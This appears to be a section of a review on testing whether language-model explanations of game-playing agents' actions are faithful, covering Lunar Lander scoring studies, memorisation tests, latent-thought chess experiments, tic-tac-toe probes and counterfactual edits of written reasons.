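Human experts scored the results from 0 to 2. "Soundness" measures whether an explanation is right about what the action does and how it serves the goal. "Fidelity" here means something different from a surrogate's agreement with a policy: it measures whether the explanation names the features with the highest attribution scores. These are the average soundness scores for 15 Lunar Lander states over three runs:

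| Language model | Single prompt | Search over drafts | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.93 | 2.00 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 | 1.90 | |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 1.39 | 1.57 | |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.81 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

All of these models are old, so their low scores don't show what current ones can do. As the last row shows, the smallest model learned with 500 examples to write sound commentary on this game almost every time.

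The fidelity scores add little. With a single prompt in Lunar Lander, they never differ from the soundness scores by more than 0.03. The prompt included the attributions, so fidelity mostly measures whether the model repeated them. If the attributions misrepresent the policy, an explanation can score 2 for fidelity and still be wrong about the policy.

### When a true explanation scores zero

Under the scoring rules, an explanation that contradicts the agent's objective gets 0 for soundness, which automatically makes its fidelity score 0 too. One of the researchers' examples of an explanation that scores 0 is that the lander pushes left to move away from the pad. But a badly trained policy might do that. The true explanation would then score 0, while an invented account of how the push helps the landing could score 2. The question in the prompt is also how the action helps the lander reach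 the pad, which assumes that it does.

The scores therefore measure how well a language model can find a good reason for an action. For a competent policy, that reason may often be close to the true one, but it explains why the move is good rather than what the network computed.

The search over drafts also rewards fluent writing, because it scores soundness, fidelity and fluency at up to two points each, making fluency worth a third of the maximum score.

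Belouadah and colleagues also tried to automate the scoring by having three language models vote as judges. The judges identified only 66 percent of the unsound explanations and rated more than 18 percent of them fully sound. They correctly classified one of 12 explanations that the experts considered partly sound. They tended to give full marks to fluent explanations that got a few effects right and were vague about the rest. The paper's abstract reports agreement of 0.77 with the experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but its detailed results give 0.63 for soundness and 0.61 for fidelity.

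### Does the model already know the game?

Lunar Lander is a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, so a language model's training text probably includes many descriptions of it. The explanation "It came down too fast and tipped over" would fit a large share of crashes, even if the model had not used the record of the crash it was explaining.

In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They collected 44 failures in Lunar Lander and 47 in Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a grid of ice with holes in it and sometimes slips sideways. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 explained each failure twice, once from a short prompt and once from a long one that included the game's documentation. The models received states and actions, plus rewards in Lunar Lander, but no attributions or other information from inside the policy.

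GPT-5 then scored the 546 explanations on correctness, judged against a person's explanation, and on helpfulness, relevance, coherence, conciseness and how well the answer followed the prompt. Short prompts led to better scores on all six measures, although the difference in correctness was small. GPT-5's own explanations scored highest on most measures, narrowly ahead of DeepSeek-R1's, but this lead means little because GPT-5 also did the scoring. One of the researchers read all the judged explanations and found the scores mostly reliable.

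To test whether the models relied on recall, the researchers removed every mention of Lunar Lander from the prompt and reversed the representation of the state. Correctness rose for DeepSeek-R1 but fell for GPT-5 and Llama 3.2. The explanations by GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 still scored about the same or better on the other measures, becoming more concise and apparently more helpful.

Suntharamoorthy and colleagues consider this consistent with GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 drawing on memory, and with DeepSeek-R1 relying more on the record. They also acknowledge that their disguise may not have hidden the game completely. Removing the game's name also removes a clue that the aim is to land gently on a pad, so even a model that relied entirely on the record would have less information. A sharper test would keep the name but change how the game works, for instance by swapping the effects of the left and right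 engines and stating this in the prompt. A model that worked from memory would still describe the original effects.

An explanation of a failure can be correct without explaining anything about the policy. In one Frozen Lake example, the agent's last action was to go right, where there was a hole. "It moved into a hole" correctly explains the failure, but not why the network preferred to go right.

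### Comparing what drives an answer and its explanation

*Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) describes a way to measure faithfulness when the language model itself makes the decision. Admoni defines an explanation as faithful when the features it emphasises match those that drive the decision. The method computes attributions for both the model's answer and its explanation, then compares them.

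*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), the study behind this part of Admoni's work, used multiple-choice questions instead of games. It computed attributions with LIME, one of the methods tested on Atari screens, using 500 altered versions of each example. It then compared the two rankings of the input words with Spearman's correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of words and $d_i$ is the difference between word i's rank for the answer and its rank for the explanation. If four words rank 1, 2, 3, 4 for the answer, the explanation scores 0.8 when they rank 1, 2, 4, 3 for it and −1 when their order is reversed. The study generated five explanations for each question and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest. Admoni reports that this kind of training improves the match without making the answers worse, and that the match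 has little to do with whether the answers are right.

A high correlation shows that the same words influence the answer and the explanation. It doesn't show whether the explanation is accurate. If a chess prompt mentions a pinned knight, the word "knight" could strongly influence both the move and an explanation that wrongly describes the knight as free to move.

Admoni also uses language models to summarise whole policies from many recorded episodes. Users strongly preferred these summaries to demonstrations of the agent's play, and the summaries closely matched experts' analyses. But Admoni acknowledges that more abstract and fluent summaries are harder to check against the agent's behaviour. In the StarCraft and Ms. Pac-Man studies, users' satisfaction was a poor guide to an explanation's accuracy.

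### A chess player with a silent scratchpad

Some language models do part of their intermediate work without words, by feeding a vector from their last layer back in as the next input, where a word would normally go. Researchers often treat these "latent thoughts" as a scratchpad that the model uses before it answers. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) tested this in chess by replacing the vectors and checking whether the moves changed.

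Kshirsagar started with Qwen3-14B, an open language model, and trained it to imitate 12,002 examples. Each consisted of a position, a good move verified by Stockfish and a written explanation in five sections, such as king safety and threats. Further training replaced the first two sections with four vectors, leaving the other three sections and the move in words. The last stage was reinforcement learning with the reward

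$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{for an illegal move, unreadable output or false claim of checkmate} \\ e^{-\ell/120} & \text{for any other legal move} \end{cases}$$

where ℓ is how much worse the move is than Stockfish's best, in hundredths of a pawn. A move that loses a pawn's worth of advantage earns about 0.43. (A correct claim of checkmate would earn 1, but the test positions contained no checkmates.)

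On 100 test positions, reinforcement learning raised the share of legal moves from 48 to 61 percent and reduced false claims of checkmate from 19 to none. The two changes may be closely connected, because if none of the 19 false claims counted as a legal move, 48 of the other 81 answers, or 59 percent, were already legal before reinforcement learning. The model remained a very weak player, matching Stockfish's first choice in 9 or 10 percent of positions throughout.

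Kshirsagar compared the undisturbed model with five interventions on the four vectors. The table shows the percentage of legal moves before and after reinforcement learning, with a larger test of the final model in the last column:

| Contents of the four positions | Before, 100 boards | After, 100 boards | After, 1,000 boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own vectors | 48 | 58 | 56.7 |
| One average vector in all four | 48 | 58 | 56.5 |
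| Random vectors of normal size | 48 | 60 | 55.5 |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44 | 57 | 54.7 |
| Padding | 39 | 53 | 46.1 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 | 11.3 |

(The final model's 58 percent differs from the earlier 61 because of small numerical variations between runs.)

Neither the average vector nor the random ones had a statistically detectable effect on the legality of the moves, even on 1,000 boards. Legality doesn't capture a switch from one legal move to another, but the moves themselves hardly changed either. On the 100 boards, the final model gave the same move as before 92 percent of the time with the average vector and 91 percent with random ones. Kshirsagar also compared the vectors from different boards and found a cosine similarity of 0.992, where 1 means exactly the same direction, so the vectors could hardly have contained much information about the position.

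Random vectors did no harm, even though they contain no more information about the board than zeros do, so the collapse with zeros is not proof that the model needs its scratchpad. In the larger test, only 19 percent of the outputs with zeros were in a readable format, but about 59 percent of those contained a legal move, which is close to the usual rate. The zeros seem to have disrupted the writing of an answer more than the choice of a move, although the readable answers may have come from easier positions.

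This also affects Kshirsagar's claim that reinforcement learning made the model more robust. With zeros, the final model kept 9 of its 58 legal moves and the earlier one kept 1 of 48. The difference in proportion is statistically significant, but the two models lost nearly the same number of legal moves, 49 and 47.

The experiment gives good evidence that this model's moves don't depend on the content of its vectors. It is weaker evidence about latent thoughts in general, because it covers one model and one training run, and rewards for the moves could not directly improve the vectors. Kshirsagar tried a variant in which they could, and it reached only 50 percent legal moves, but the training method may have caused this. Kshirsagar also discusses Switch, a language model for mathematics, in which random vectors reduced accuracy by 9.5 percentage points. That test used only problems the undisturbed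 model had solved, so a disturbance could only lower the score.

### The same explanation for different boards

Kshirsagar never altered the three sections that the model still wrote in words. The model could have worked out its move in those sections, so the experiment doesn't show whether written reasons determine moves. The text does offer some evidence about the false claims of checkmate.

Before reinforcement learning, the model produced 96 such claims across the six conditions. The explanations for these claims had an average text similarity of 0.68 between different boards, compared with 0.27 for explanations of actual moves. For one board, the model wrote that the rook on e7 "delivers a perpetual check" and leaves the black king no escape. The piece giving check was a bishop on e6, and Black could block the check by moving a knight to f7. Perpetual check is also a way to force a draw,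 not a form of checkmate. On an unrelated board, the model wrote the same sentence about a rook on h7.

An explanation in stock wording can still be faithful, since a person can report a real calculation in a set phrase. But when the phrase also names the wrong piece and misuses a term, the model was much more likely completing a familiar pattern than describing something it had worked out about the board.

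### What training changed in a tic-tac-toe player

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, looked for signs of strategic thinking inside three small language models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) that learned tic-tac-toe by reinforcement learning. The game has 5,478 legal positions, so a program can label every one with its best moves.

The strongest model chose the best move 71 percent of the time in a test that excluded rotations and reflections of training positions. Without this training, the models scored between 0.4 and 8.0 percent in the same answer format. The improvement over guessing was largest in positions with the most legal moves. With at least five, the model was right 63.6 percent of the time, compared with 39.2 percent for random legal moves. With one or two, the figures were 83.1 and 76.0 percent.

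Nagar and Tan then trained probes on the activations of that model's middle layer. They scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes for whose turn it was and for how far the game had progressed scored 1.000 both before and after the model's training. Probes for the strategic situation, such as having to block an opponent's line, scored 0.686 before and 0.684 after. The model played far better after training, but the probes detected this information no more accurately.

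Nagar and Tan also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as combinations of a few features at a time, and found that training had reorganized the representations in the middle layers. At layer 12, by their measure, the progress of the game became about eight times more prominent, and whose turn it was became much less prominent. They conclude that the models improved by relying more on information already explicit in the prompt, not by forming new strategic concepts.

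Their causal tests only partly support this conclusion. The researchers took 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves and copied activations from one board's run into the other's. At layer 25 of 28, this produced the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without the patch. At layers 13, 17 and 21, it changed nothing. The move may already be determined by layer 25, in which case the patch just copied it. The output also stayed the same when the researchers steered the middle layers along the direction that represents whose turn it is, so a feature's prominence in those layers is not evidence that the model uses it to choose a move.

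Nagar and Tan used probes to read the activations at the last word of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. If a model worked out only while writing that it had to block, the probes would miss it. This limit matters even more for written reasons. Nagar and Tan acknowledge it, and also that they tested only the concepts on their own list.

### Editing the reason and keeping the position

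A researcher can directly test whether a written reason affects a move by letting the model write its reasons, stopping it before it gives the move, editing the text and having the model continue. The position in the prompt stays the same. If the reason matters, the move should change in the way the edited reason implies. Replacing a driving system's "keep lane" with "turn right" applies the same idea.

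In an invented chess position, White's bishop on d4 can capture a black knight on e5 or another on a7. Two language models, C and D, both write that only the knight on e5 is undefended, and both usually capture it. The table shows how often each captures on a7 instead after different edits:

| Text before the move | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Original: only the e5 knight is undefended | 10% | 10% |
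| Same meaning, different words | 11% | 10% |
| Squares swapped: only the a7 knight is undefended | 65% | 11% |
| Reason deleted | 30% | 10% |

Let s be the position, r′ the edited reason, $r_c$ the reworded original and m′ the move that the edited reason implies. The effect of the reason's content is

$$E = P(m' \mid s, r') - P(m' \mid s, r_c),$$

which is 0.54 for model C and 0.01 for model D. Comparing the edit with a rewording, instead of with the untouched text, allows for any effect of tampering with the text at all.

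Deleting the reason is a weaker test than editing it, because deletion may leave the model with an unusual input, as the padding and zeros did in Kshirsagar's chess model, and that alone could worsen its play. If the model switches to the move the edited reason recommends, general disruption is a much less likely explanation. The researcher also has to remove any sentence that announces the move. If the text ends with "so the bishop takes on e5", changing the square might show only that the model copies the last line.

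### What a change of move would establish, and what no change would

Model C's result would show that the content of the reason affects the move in this position, but not that the model found the move by that reasoning. The model might have favoured the capture on e5 from the start, written a reason to suit it, and then followed its own text. Asking for a move before the model writes any text would help to test this. If the model already captures on e5 nine times in ten, the written reason probably isn't the source of the choice. The result also wouldn't show whether the move is good, since model C follows the swapped sentence even though it is false.

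Model D's result would show that its move doesn't depend on that sentence in this position. The sentence could still give the actual reason for the move. The model's layers may compute which knights are defended, and both the move and the sentence may be based on that result. The model may also have compared the altered sentence with the board and disregarded the alteration.

A researcher has to edit the board to find out whether model D's choice depends on the defenders. Adding a black pawn on d6 would protect the knight on e5, so the original reason would no longer hold. If model D then stopped capturing the knight, the reason would have been right about what the choice depended on, even though writing it down did not affect the choice.

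Researchers can also test a language model's commentary on another policy by editing the state, as with the claim that an agent fled because an enemy was near. If the model writes that the lander fired its left engine to reduce a tilt to the left, a researcher can set the tilt to zero and run the policy again. If the policy still fires the left engine, the tilt wasn't necessary for the choice, although the craft's rotation might have been enough without it. Unlike a score for soundness, this test could also confirm a true explanation of a bad move.
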